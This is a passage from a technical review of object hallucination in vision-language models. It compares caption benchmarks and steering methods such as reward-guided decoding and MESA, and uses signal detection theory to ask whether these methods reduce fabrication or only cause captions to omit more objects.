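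Matching the number of objects is a stronger control than matching the number of words. If two models each name nine different objects in the same photo, the one with fewer fabrications must name more objects that are really there, so its precision and recall are both higher. CCEval matches object counts only approximately, since InstructBLIP named 8.0 objects per caption and the other three models named between 9.1 and 9.3.

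Scores also depend on how researchers average them. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), AMBER averages the scores of individual captions, while CHAIR_i pools the object mentions from all captions. If one caption names a single object and gets it wrong, and another names nine correctly, the fabrication rate is 50% with AMBER's method and 10% with CHAIR_i's.

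### Errors in the yardstick

No list of a photo's objects is complete. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, so a correct mention of a coffee table could count as a fabrication. Rohrbach and colleagues therefore also accept objects mentioned in human captions. People leave objects out of captions too, and using either source alone gave fabrication rates that were too high.

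If the list of annotated objects is incomplete, a model that has only become more cautious can appear to have become more accurate. Suppose a photo contains eleven objects but annotators listed only ten. A caption correctly names eight listed objects and the unlisted one, and also names an object that isn't in the photo. Its measured CHAIR_i is 20%, although only one of its ten mentions is wrong, and its measured recall is 80%. After steering, the model drops both the invented object and the unlisted one. Steering has removed one fabrication and added one omission, but measured CHAIR_i falls to zero and measured recall stays at 80%, as if it had removed two fabrications and added no omissions.

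Word matching also causes false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that CHAIR's matching ignores context, so it often counts the colour "orange" as the fruit. They excluded words it consistently misclassified. Without that correction, a method that made captions mention fewer colours could appear to reduce fabrication.

Other errors hide fabrications, so a model that invents unusual things will look more precise than it is. CHAIR ignores anything outside its 80 kinds of object, so an invented lamp doesn't count. AMBER discards nouns that are not on its list of annotated objects, which removes words such as "distance" and "side" but also any invented object that isn't listed.

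Lists can also include objects that a model has little chance of seeing. Zhai and colleagues found that some of COCO's labelled objects were hard even for people to make out, because they were small, blurred or partly hidden. Other labels, including some in POPE, are wrong, so a caption can get credit for fabricating an object. Both problems make a cautious model look worse.

These errors don't cancel when researchers compare a model before and after steering, because steering changes how many objects the model mentions and which ones. An evaluator can estimate the errors' effect on the comparison by hand-checking a sample of captions from each condition, including mentions that the automatic method ignored.

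### Scoring completeness along with correctness

Some newer evaluations start from a detailed list of what a good answer should contain. For *CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), people wrote long captions for 300 images, and the researchers split these into individual facts. A language model reads a new caption, without seeing the image, and marks whether the caption gets each fact right, gets it wrong or doesn't mention it. Coverage is the share of facts the caption mentions, rightly or wrongly, and precision is the share of those facts it gets right. Multiplying the two gives the share of all the facts that the caption describes correctly.

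Among the open models tested, coverage ranged from 41% to 69% and precision from 45% to 86%, and models that scored higher on one did not reliably score higher on the other. CAPEval's precision is not equivalent to one minus CHAIR_i, because an invented object, such as a fork, doesn't count against precision if no fact on the list concerns it.

Liu and colleagues also used captions from ten models as training data. Coverage better predicted how well newly trained vision-language models understood images, while precision better predicted how well image generators performed. Ten caption sources provide limited evidence, but the results suggest that the best balance between fabrication and omission depends on what the captions are for.

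GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta, applies a similar approach to questions that people might ask about something in front of them, such as what a dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, assembled 1,813 questions about photos, most of which people took with smart glasses. Each question has about 15 checks, in three tiers of importance with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A language model judges whether the answer meets each check, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. The score for each tier is

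(met + 0.5 × partial − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partial + missing + 2 × contradicted)

A contradiction therefore lowers the score more than an omission does. If an answer scores about 55%, adding a claim that addresses a missing check raises the expected score only if the claim is at least about 70% likely to be right.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of the 14 models, at 58.7%. It missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%. Omissions outnumbered contradictions for every model, and the weakest missed about two thirds of the checks.

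The penalty for contradictions can affect the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 50.5%. Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer checks (2.6% against 5.2%) but missed more (38.6% against 32.6%). If the scoring penalized contradictions no more than omissions and weighted all checks equally, Opus 4.6 would score higher, at about 56% against 52%.

Most of the omissions GAMUT counts are of information that the image doesn't show. For example, a photo of a dish doesn't show how to cook it, so a model can miss that check because it lacks the knowledge or because it kept its answer brief. When the researchers named the subject in the question and removed the photo, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%, which still left many checks unmet. Like CAPEval, GAMUT doesn't count false claims that no check covers.

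The ranking stayed largely the same when two other models acted as judges, so it doesn't depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro being the main judge. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the checks. Even after people revised them, the checks may still favour the facts that Gemini tends to include, and changing the judge would not reveal that bias.

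## What steering does to captions

Most steering methods come with one recommended setting, so their caption results show one point before steering and one after. A few methods let the user adjust the setting, and their results show how fabrication and coverage change together.

### Captions with an adjustable control

An early example is HallE-Control (2023), by Zhai and colleagues, who argued that people may sometimes want a model to guess what else a scene contains. They used a detector to sort the labelled objects in COCO photos into those it could find and those it missed. They then assembled two sets of captions, one mentioning only the objects the detector found and one that also mentioned the missed ones. On these captions they trained a single added layer, a matrix W, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The layer alters the model's last activation, e, just before the model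 computes its logits:

new e = e + ε × We

The control value ε was −1 when the layer trained on the restricted captions and +1 when it trained on the fuller ones. A user can choose any value in between. The table gives results on 100 photos for LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. CHAIR_i is the share of mentioned objects that are fabricated.

| Control value | 7B: CHAIR_i | 7B: coverage | 7B: words | 13B: CHAIR_i | 13B: coverage | 13B: words |
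|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 25.3% | 33.6% | 110 | 16.0% | 33.4% | 109 |
| +1 | 26.6% | 32.8% | 109 | 14.6% | 36.1% | 102 |
| +0.5 | 27.9% | 34.0% | 109 | 14.4% | 32.3% | 104 |
| −0.5 | 24.9% | 35.9% | 118 | 13.8% | 33.1% | 106 |
| −1 | 20.9% | 33.9% | 134 | 6.4% | 34.4% | 136 |

Coverage barely changed and followed no clear trend, while fabrication was lowest at the −1 setting. Shorter captions can't explain this, because captions were longest at that setting. Steering does not give very gradual control, though, and in the larger model it did almost nothing until the last step.

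The paper's headline figure, a 44% reduction in fabrication, comes from a different experiment. Zhai and colleagues trained the smaller model to put brackets around objects it was guessing, and CHAIR_i fell from 25.3% to 14.0%. But the published counts imply about 1.3 fabrications per caption outside the brackets and another 1.1 inside them, and the 14.0% matches a calculation that leaves out the ones inside. Including them gives about 26%, so the brackets mark which objects to doubt but don't reduce fabrication. The 13B model in the table also learned to use brackets, so the 7B results are a cleaner test of the control.

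### Reward-guided decoding

Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, built a control that chooses between whole sentences. It works as follows:

1. The captioning model writes 30 candidates for the next sentence, drawing words at random according to its own probabilities.
2. Two scoring systems rate the caption so far with each candidate added.
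3. The method combines the ratings into one score: w × (hallucination reward) + (1 − w) × (recall reward).
4. It keeps the candidate with the highest score and repeats the process until the caption ends.

The hallucination reward is higher for captions with less fabrication. It comes from a small vision-language model that the researchers trained on pairs of responses, one of which had fewer fabrications. The model scored the better response higher in 82% of new pairs from the same datasets, but in only 68% of pairs from a different dataset. For the recall reward, a detector lists the objects in the image, and a program estimates what share of them the caption mentions. On COCO photos, the detector found only 56% of the labelled objects, and 37% of its detections were wrong.

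At w = 1 only the hallucination reward counts, and at w = 0 only the recall reward does. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 on 5,000 COCO photos.

| Setting | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | Recall | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 15.05% | 48.94% | 81.30% | 90 |
| w = 1 | 4.53% | 18.19% | 76.04% | 96 |
| w = 0.75 | 4.76% | 19.28% | 76.84% | 96 |
| w = 0.5 | 5.34% | 22.54% | 78.63% | 98 |
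| w = 0.25 | 7.67% | 32.63% | 81.56% | 105 |
| w = 0 | 24.20% | 73.42% | 85.23% | 109 |

At w = 0.25, the method roughly halves the fabricated share and gives slightly higher recall than ordinary decoding. A stricter threshold could not do both. The gain probably comes from the two scoring systems, which process the image themselves and so add evidence that the captioning model lacked or did not use. Considering more candidates is not enough by itself. Beam search, which compares many possible continuations by their probability, left CHAIR_i at 15.7% with 30 beams.

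Once the scoring systems are in place, lowering w reduces omissions but increases fabrication. Going from 1 to 0.5 raises recall by 2.6 points and fabrication by 0.8. Going from 0.5 to 0.25 raises recall by 2.9 points and fabrication by 2.3. Going from 0.25 to 0 raises recall by 3.7 points but fabrication by 16.5, because nothing penalises fabrication at w = 0 and the recall reward favours anything the detector wrongly reports. One example photo shows an otter beside two plastic discs. The ordinary caption misidentifies the otter as a brown bear. At w = 1, the caption correctly mentions an otter and two circular objects. At w = 0, it adds details of the ground but also invents a boat.

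Unlike changing w, generating more candidates both reduces fabrication and improves recall, but it takes longer. On one type of graphics chip, an ordinary caption took 1.4 seconds, a guided one with 10 candidates took 6.8, and a guided one with 30 took 14.8. At w = 1, CHAIR_i was 5.8% with 10 candidates and 4.5% with 30.

The same value of w can balance fabrication and omission differently on different photos. On the AMBER benchmark, even w = 1 beat ordinary decoding on both measures: the fabricated share fell from 7.6% to 3.4%, and coverage rose from 49.3% to 52.4%. Mañas and colleagues attribute the difference from COCO to the number of objects in the photos. The detector found about 21 per photo in COCO and 10 in AMBER. Mentioning one more object therefore raises the recall reward by about a twentieth on COCO and a tenth on AMBER, so the same w makes captions more cautious in crowded scenes.

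Replacing the detector with DETR at w = 0.5 raised COCO recall from 78.6% to 82.0% with almost no change in CHAIR_i, but lowered AMBER coverage from 60.8% to 53.5%. The usual version of DETR was trained on COCO, which may explain why it helps most with the objects labeled in COCO.

Gains were smaller on two newer models that fabricated less to begin with. For Llama-3.2-Vision at w = 0.5, CHAIR_i fell from 5.8% to 4.8% while recall held at 71.5%. For the much smaller SmolVLM-2, CHAIR_i fell from 6.1% to 5.0% and recall fell from 70.2% to 69.9%. Steering still seems to have improved the tradeoff between fabrication and omission in both models, though by much less than in LLaVA-1.5.

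### Fewer fabrications, less content

Other methods reduce fabrication partly by leaving more out of captions. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, looked for heads whose attention to the image drops when the model mentions a fabricated object. They switched off the candidates one at a time and kept the 32 with the largest effect on the probability of fabricated words. They trained a small adapter that changes only those heads, and added a controller that penalises object words when the heads pay little attention to the image.

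On 400 COCO photos, combining the adapter with the controller reduced CHAIR_i from 15.6% to 9.6% and CHAIR_s from 37% to 23%. Captions shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The shortening comes from the adapter, which was trained to prefer COCO's human-written captions over the model's own longer ones. The adapter is a form of training, so only the controller is strictly steering. The controller alone left captions at 62 words and lowered CHAIR_i to 14.1%, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Its penalty is weak by design. Even if the heads ignored the image completely, it would subtract only 0.8 from an object word's logit, cutting the word's odds by just over half.

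Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of what a stricter threshold would have done instead. CHAIR in effect treats a caption as 80 yes/no answers, one for each kind of object the metric covers. Suppose an average photo contains four of these kinds. The unsteered captions mention 78% of the kinds that are present, and a CHAIR_i of 15.6% implies that they also mention about 0.76% of the absent ones. These rates give a d' of 3.20. With d' unchanged, a threshold strict enough to lower recall to 70% would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.37% and CHAIR_i to 9.2%. The steered captions scored 9.6%, so a stricter threshold could account for the whole improvement.

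Sandhu and colleagues also compared captions under fixed length limits:

| Limit in tokens | Unsteered: words | Unsteered: CHAIR_s | Unsteered: CHAIR_i | Steered: words | Steered: CHAIR_s | Steered: CHAIR_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0% | 10.7% | 27.9 | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5% | 13.8% | 29.6 | 23.0% | 9.6% |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3% | 17.9% | 43.7 | 21.5% | 9.2% |

The steered captions contain fewer fabrications at every limit, and the gap widens as the limit rises. Sandhu and colleagues conclude that cutting captions off does not explain the whole reduction, but they acknowledge that the steered captions are still shorter under each limit. Cutting the unsteered captions from 84 words to 50 lowers their CHAIR_i from 17.9% to 10.7%. The closest match in length is between these 50-word captions and the 44-word steered captions, whose CHAIR_i is 9.2%. The difference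 in CHAIR_i is within the margin of error, but the difference in CHAIR_s (28.0% against 21.5%) is slightly outside it.

The runs also appear to have differed in more than the token limit. The steered captions had a lower CHAIR_s, the share of captions with a fabrication, at a limit of 128 tokens than at 80. If the model always picks the most likely word, a higher limit can only add to a caption, so it can't lower that share.

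The choice of heads mattered. On 200 other photos, an adapter for the chosen heads gave a CHAIR_s of 10%, while one for random heads in the same layers gave 40%, no better than its unsteered baseline. But this doesn't show whether the chosen heads help the model recognise objects or mainly affect how much it writes.

### Why some steering shortens captions

The vectors in VTI, which come from partly hidden images and false captions, also shorten captions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, tested why. They fed the model a fixed caption word by word, with and without VTI, and recorded the logit of the end-of-text marker. Throughout the caption, VTI brought this logit closer to the logit of the highest-scoring alternative word. The model was therefore more likely to stop with VTI than without it,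 even after the same text.

In tests on LLaVA-1.5, VTI shortened captions from 98.7 to 80.3 words and lowered recall from 77.7% to 75.1%, while CHAIR_i fell only from 13.4% to 12.0%. By the same estimate as before, a stricter threshold would have reached a CHAIR_i of 11.2% at that recall. VTI did better on Qwen-VL, where CHAIR_i fell from 14.3% to 9.3% and recall hardly changed, even though captions were 15% shorter. The words VTI removed there may have had little to do with objects.

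Shifting attention can have a similar effect. In *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (AAAI 2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues varied attention to the image and to the text separately. More attention to the image reduced fabrication and shortened captions, while more attention to the text did the opposite. Very strong attention to the image also lowered F1, because the captions lost correct content.

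VCD, which subtracts the logits for a noisy image, usually fails to reduce fabrication in captions. On LLaVA-1.5, Mañas and colleagues found that it raised CHAIR_i from 15.1% to 15.8%. Sandhu and colleagues found increases at all three length limits, and Zhang and colleagues found a rise from 13.4% to 16.0% with slightly lower recall. Yu and colleagues, however, found a reduction from 16.4% to 14.4%, but with captions 14% shorter. Some of the increases may come from random word choice. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, exempted VCD from their rule that every method always pick the most likely word.

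### Gains beyond a stricter threshold

Zhang and colleagues designed MESA to reduce fabrication without changing how the model writes in general. They argue that a steering vector based on randomly damaged images does both. MESA instead trains a small network to alter the image's features. The altered features should shift the model's most likely words toward those it would choose for a blurred, masked or missing image, without changing the probabilities of less likely words. The steering vector points from the activations for the altered features to those for the original ones.

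On Qwen-VL, MESA lowered CHAIR_i from 14.3% to 8.2% while recall stayed at 72.7% and captions grew by about one word, which is good evidence of a better trade-off between fabrication and omission. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_i fell from 13.4% to 8.6%, recall from 77.7% to 75.8%, and caption length from 98.7 to 93.5 words. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5's fabricated share fell from 10.6% to 6.4%, while coverage fell by only half a point.

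MESA's published setting may be favourable. Zhang and colleagues chose a strength of 1.4 for the CHAIR test partly because recall dropped sharply at 1.6. When the model sampled its words at random, MESA lowered recall by 0.9 to 4.2 points, depending on the sampling method. A simpler variant, which trained the network only to imitate damaged images, reduced LLaVA's CHAIR_i by less, to 12.2%, but raised recall to 79.3%.

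Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, trained a steering vector on a single image. To choose the image, they had the model describe many images several times each and picked the one whose captions varied most in how much fabricated content they contained. They then adjusted the vector to make a good caption of that image more likely and a bad one less likely. Their method adds this same vector to the model's activations for every new image.

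On LLaVA-1.5, the vector reduced CHAIR_i from 14.0% to 7.7% and recall from 81.0% to 77.3%. Shi and colleagues report that F1 rose from 73.0 to 79.5, but that version of F1 averages CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s. With ordinary precision, F1 rises only from 83.4 to 84.1. The choice of training image also matters greatly. Vectors trained on ten randomly chosen examples gave an average CHAIR_i of 9.4% and a recall of 67.4%. A stricter threshold should reach a CHAIR_i of about 5% at that recall, so these vectors probably made the model worse at telling present objects from absent ones.

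The last column below gives the CHAIR_i that changing only the threshold would produce at the steered recall, under the same assumptions as for the attention-head method.

| Method and model | CHAIR_i | Recall | CHAIR_i expected from threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, LLaVA-1.5 | 15.6% → 9.6% | 78% → 70% | 9.2% |
| VTI, LLaVA-1.5 | 13.4% → 12.0% | 77.7% → 75.1% | 11.2% |
| MESA, LLaVA-1.5 | 13.4% → 8.6% | 77.7% → 75.8% | 11.7% |
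| One-shot vector, LLaVA-1.5 | 14.0% → 7.7% | 81.0% → 77.3% | 10.6% |
| Reward-guided, w = 1, LLaVA-1.5 | 15.1% → 4.5% | 81.3% → 76.0% | 10.2% |
| MESA, Qwen-VL | 14.3% → 8.2% | 72.7% → 72.7% | 14.3% |

MESA, the one-shot vector and reward-guided decoding all do better than a stricter threshold would, but the attention-head method and VTI on LLaVA-1.5 do not. These estimates assume that the evidence varies equally for present and absent objects. In yes/no tests of LLaVA-1.5, the z-ROC slope was closer to 0.75. With that slope, the expected figures for this model fall to 7.3%, 10.4%, 11.1%, 9.4% and 8.6%, in the order of the table, and the same methods still do better than a stricter threshold would.

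The conclusion is least secure for the one-shot vector. At a slope of 0.56, the lowest estimate from the yes/no results on the popular questions, a threshold alone would reach about 8.1%, close to the observed 7.7%. The estimates also ignore repeated mentions and wrong labels, and they count objects the model never got to as falling below the threshold. The conclusion depends much less on these assumptions where steering leaves recall unchanged or raises it, as with MESA on Qwen-VL and reward-guided decoding at w = 0.25. The same is true of the gated method in *Steer Where It Matters*, which reduced fabrication while coverage rose slightly.

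### Results without recall

Several recent studies report large reductions in fabrication but don't report recall, so we can't tell whether they improved the trade-off curve between fabrication and omission. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tests when to steer during a caption. Its steering vector points from the model's activations without the image to its activations with the image. A gate adds the vector only when the current activation points too far away from that direction. The gate opens more easily when the model's prediction of the previous word had high entropy, meaning that the probabilities were spread over many words.

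An adaptive gate might do better simply because it opens more often. To check, the researchers also tested a fixed gate that they had loosened until it opened equally often. The results are for LLaVA-1.5:

| Gate | Share of steps steered | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 53.0% | 15.3% |
| Fixed | 21% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Fixed, loosened | 58% | 30.5% | 14.0% |
| Entropy-based | 58% | 29.0% | 13.6% |

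Half of the improvement in CHAIR_s over the original fixed gate comes from opening the gate more often, and better timing may explain the rest. But the difference in timing accounts for only 1.5 points of CHAIR_s and 0.4 points of CHAIR_i, and the paper reports no margins of error. The method's CHAIR_s advantage over the fixed gate grew from 0.5 points with a limit of 64 tokens to 3 points with a limit of 512, as one would expect if the method needs earlier words to work from.

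CHAIR_s fell by almost half between no steering and the entropy-based gate, while CHAIR_i fell by only a ninth. If every object mention in a caption were equally likely to be a fabrication, captions would have gone from about 4.5 object mentions to 2.3, although they were only 9% shorter. The remaining fabrications may instead have been concentrated in fewer captions.

In the paper's street scene example, the unsteered caption mentions a frisbee that isn't in the image. It also mentions a bus, which the researchers do not list as an error. The entropy-gated caption mentions neither. Alvi and colleagues acknowledge that future tests should measure coverage.

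Yu and colleagues' full method has the same gap. It runs the model once with more attention to the image and once with more attention to the text, then favours words that score better in the image-heavy run. For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_i fell from 16.4% to 8.1%, while captions shortened from 108.7 to 98.4 words. PAI, which combines stronger attention to the image with a contrast against an image-free run, had a CHAIR_i of 10.3% and captions of 85.2 words. The new method therefore fabricated less than PAI while keeping more text, and GPT-4V rated its captions as more detailed. These results are encouraging, but the published scores are the best of 20 runs and may be inflated.

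*HIME* (Akl, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) also reports a result for Qwen3-VL, a more recent model than LLaVA-1.5. The method compares a model's activations for true and false captions, then removes from the model's weights the directions that best separate the two. It makes stronger edits in layers whose attention hardly differs between true and false captions. HIME is closely related to steering but is not an example of it, because it edits the weights once, in advance.

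On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, HIME reduced CHAIR_s from 8.4% to 6.0% and CHAIR_i from 4.6% to 3.4%. The main results don't include recall or caption length, but they do include BLEU, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions. BLEU fell from 9.8 to 8.9, which could mean that the captions left out objects or only that they used different words. On LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4V rated HIME's captions as more accurate than the unedited model's but slightly less detailed, which would fit a small loss of content.

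## Whether one threshold governs both errors

Signal detection theory puts fabrication and omission on one scale of evidence with one threshold, so at fixed sensitivity any change that reduces one error increases the other. But if the two errors have separate causes, a developer might be able to reduce one without changing the other.

The margin m between "yes" and "no" has a fixed cut-off at zero, so in one sense there is certainly a single threshold. But the inputs to m can vary. If a model adds a bonus to the margin for some objects, or favours one answer for objects and the other for colours, the effect is the same as giving each kind of content its own threshold.

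### The case for two causes

Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, argue that omission and fabrication have different causes. In their example of omission, a photo shows a person holding a spoon, but the model says there is no spoon. The attention heads that usually locate objects were focused on the spoon. The researchers conclude that the model had picked up the spoon's features but had too little confidence in them when putting them into words. In their example of fabrication, a photo shows a toilet, and the model says there is also a sink. Toilets and sinks often appear together in training images, so the model may have learned to treat parts of a toilet as evidence of a sink.

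They then divided images into the regions that these heads attended to most and least, and strengthened attention to each in turn. Strengthening attention to the most-attended regions made the model answer yes more often, and strengthening it to the least-attended regions made the model answer no more often, whether or not the object was there.

Their remedy, visual potential field calibration (VPFC), uses the observation that the most-attended parts of the image tend to cluster when an object is present and scatter when it is absent. VPFC finds the centre of these parts and slightly strengthens attention in a square around it. If the parts are clustered, the square covers the most-attended region, which favours answering yes. If they are scattered, the square includes regions that received little attention, which favours answering no. VPFC then measures how this slight boost changes the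 activations and adds four times that change.

The accuracy and F1 scores for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE imply these rates:

| POPE set | Method | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No steering | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.76 | +0.66 |
| Random | VPFC | 81.7% | 2.1% | 2.94 | +0.57 |
| Popular | No steering | 75.8% | 6.2% | 2.24 | +0.42 |
| Popular | VPFC | 83.1% | 7.9% | 2.37 | +0.23 |
| Adversarial | No steering | 76.2% | 9.0% | 2.05 | +0.31 |
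| Adversarial | VPFC | 78.0% | 6.4% | 2.29 | +0.37 |

VPFC reduced omissions on all three sets. Fabrications held steady on one, rose on another and fell on the third, so the claim that VPFC adds no fabrications is slightly too strong.

The scores also have problems. VPFC's hit rates on the popular and adversarial sets differ by the equivalent of about 77 questions, although the two sets normally share their questions about present objects. If the random set is balanced, the paper's scores for VCD on it imply a false-alarm rate below zero, which is impossible. In captions, VPFC lowered CHAIR_i from 15.6% to 13.8%, but the paper doesn't report the corresponding recall.

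### Separate causes on one scale

In signal detection theory, the two errors can have different causes. Omissions come from the lower end of the distribution of evidence for present objects, where a spoon may be small or half hidden. Fabrications come from the upper end of the distribution for absent objects, where a toilet may resemble a sink. Strengthening weak features would move the first distribution up, and weakening false associations would move the second down. Either change would increase sensitivity.

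A treatment for one cause also changes the criterion, even if the threshold doesn't move. If the "present" hump moves up by Δ, d' rises by Δ and c falls by half of Δ. VPFC's results on the random set fit this pattern, with d' up by 0.18, c down by 0.10 and no change in fabrications.

The attention experiments also fit a single scale, because answering yes more often, whether or not the object is present, is a shift in criterion. When Si and colleagues skipped the centring step and strengthened the most-attended regions directly, accuracy on the adversarial set fell below the unsteered model's. VPFC's advantage therefore seems to come from an extra piece of evidence, which is whether the model's attention is clustered or scattered.

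However, if a test mixes content with different thresholds, both errors can fall without better evidence. Like a gate that opens regardless of content, this mixing lowers the calculated d'. With criteria of −1.00 for objects and +1.00 for colours, a model with a d' of 2.12 would appear to have a d' of 1.35. Moving both criteria to zero would cut both error rates from 25% to 14% and bring the calculated d' back to 2.12, although the model would distinguish each kind of content only as well as before.

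### Attributes and individual objects

Models seem to treat objects and attributes differently. Pham and Schott found that InstructBLIP leans toward yes on objects and toward no on attributes, and this pattern mostly held for the two other models they tested. The table uses their results with randomly chosen wrong answers. Its last column gives −z(F), the threshold's height above the centre of the "absent" hump.

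| Model | Questions | H | F | d' | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Objects | 92% | 31% | 1.94 | −0.46 | 0.51 |
| LLaVA | Attributes | 67% | 34% | 0.86 | −0.02 | 0.41 |
| InstructBLIP | Objects | 91% | 19% | 2.21 | −0.24 | 0.86 |
| InstructBLIP | Attributes | 59% | 14% | 1.29 | +0.42 | 1.06 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Objects | 99% | 91% | 0.93 | −1.82 | −1.36 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Attributes | 52% | 38% | 0.37 | +0.12 | 0.30 |

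One threshold can explain LLaVA's errors on both object and attribute questions. Its evidence about attributes is weaker, so the "present" distribution lies closer to the "absent" one and the midpoint between them is lower. This raises c, which is the threshold's distance above the midpoint, even though the threshold has hardly moved. The same effect explains about 70% of the change in InstructBLIP's criterion. It can't explain the results for mPLUG-Owl, which said yes to 91% of absent objects but only 38% of wrong attributes. Either mPLUG-Owl's threshold or its "absent" distribution must differ between the two kinds of question. We can't tell which from yes and no answers, because they depend only on the distance between the threshold and the distribution.

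Thresholds may also differ between objects. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, blacked out one object in each of 500 photos, leaving the rest of the scene visible. LLaVA-1.5-7B found 95% of the objects in the original photos but also reported 51% of the blacked-out ones. In an example caption for a photo with a remote control, the model gave "TV" and "laptop" higher logits than other absent objects. Raising the logits of objects that suit the scene has the same effect as lowering the threshold for them.

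A single correction to the logit of "yes" would not remove these differences. Correcting each object separately could reduce both errors. But removing the bonus entirely would discard useful information, since televisions are more common near remote controls.

### Position in a caption

Captions are a harder test of the theory because each word depends on the ones before it. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports fabrication rates for 1,500 LLaVA-1.5 captions divided into separate claims. Of the objects mentioned in the first claim, 4.1% were fabricated, compared with 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards.

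This rise could happen without any change in threshold or sensitivity, because each real object a caption names leaves fewer real objects to name. For example, a photo might contain four of 80 possible kinds of object. Suppose that at any point, the candidates for the next mention are 80% of the present objects not yet named and 0.5% of the absent ones. The caption then starts with an average of 3.2 real candidates and 0.38 fabricated ones, so 11% are fabricated. After it has named three real objects, the averages are 0.8 real candidates and 0.38 fabricated ones, and the fabricated share is 32%.

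Experiments by Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, are consistent with this. When they cropped photos to about a third of their area, leaving fewer objects to describe, fabrications appeared earlier in the captions. Fabrications also appeared earlier when the prompt already contained two sentences about the image and asked for other details. Length alone can't explain either result. The researchers suggest that a model short of recognisable content adds less certain objects to complete its answer. In the theory's terms, the threshold falls as the real objects run out.

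They also gave the models five different prompts for each photo. Only about 30% of the fabrications involved objects that appeared under just one prompt. The rest recurred, which suggests that most fabrications come from something stable about the image and the model, such as a misleading shape or a habitual association, rather than from random variation.

To predict fabrications, Zheng and colleagues added "There is also" to a finished caption to draw out doubtful objects, and separately prompted the model to describe what might lie outside the frame. Their method then makes those objects less likely to appear in the final caption. For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_s fell from 52.2% to 41.6% and CHAIR_i from 14.6% to 11.9%, while recall dropped only from 80.3% to 80.1%. A stricter threshold would have reduced recall more.

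An early fabrication can also cause later ones. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model write five candidates for a sentence, checked them with an object detector and kept one without fabrications. Doing this for only the second sentence reduced fabrications in later sentences and increased mentions of real objects. Intervening only at the third sentence had a similar effect. The replacement sentence may also have mentioned different real objects, so removing the false one may not explain the whole difference.

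If errors build up, the usual trade-off can fail for a caption as a whole even if it holds for each word. Suppose a stricter threshold in the second sentence removes 20 fabrications and 10 correct mentions per 100 captions, and that each of those fabrications would, on average, have led to 0.5 more fabrications later and displaced 0.6 correct mentions. The 100 captions would then contain 30 fewer fabrications and 2 more correct mentions. Estimates that treat a caption as 80 independent yes/no answers leave out this effect.

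### What the evidence is inside a model

The margin between "yes" and "no" determines the answer, but it may not reflect all the information about the image in the model's activations. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations for parts of an image into words. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-7B, the translated activations almost perfectly separated photos containing an object from random photos without it. This is an easy test, though, because random photos often show quite different scenes.

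Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge from a model's activations whether an object was present. On their altered photos, a probe near the end of the network was 94.9% accurate, compared with 80.8% for the model's own answers. They attribute the gap to the final step, which turns activations into words. But a probe also learns from labelled examples where to put its threshold, so some of the gap may reflect a better threshold instead of better evidence. Comparing areas under the ROC curve would separate these two explanations. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of construction-site photos, also points out that a successful probe shows that information is available in the activations but doesn't show that the model uses it.

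Captions and direct questions can also draw on different evidence. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to distinguish the evidence about which objects exist in LLaVA's activations for the image from the evidence in its activations for the caption so far. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) took the objects that models had fabricated in captions and asked about each one separately, showing only the image. The models denied that 44% to 62% of these objects were present. A stricter threshold alone does not explain this, because the probability of "yes" separated real from fabricated objects with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 to 0.95.

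Among objects with similar probabilities of "yes" when the model was asked about them separately, information from its activations while it wrote the caption helped distinguish real objects from fabricated ones. Wang and Lai built a checker that combines this information with the probability of "yes" and rejects the riskiest fifth of object mentions. In 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced fabrications from 431 to 183 and real objects from 1,232 to 1,198. Using the separate questions alone left more fabrications (210) and fewer real objects (1,176).

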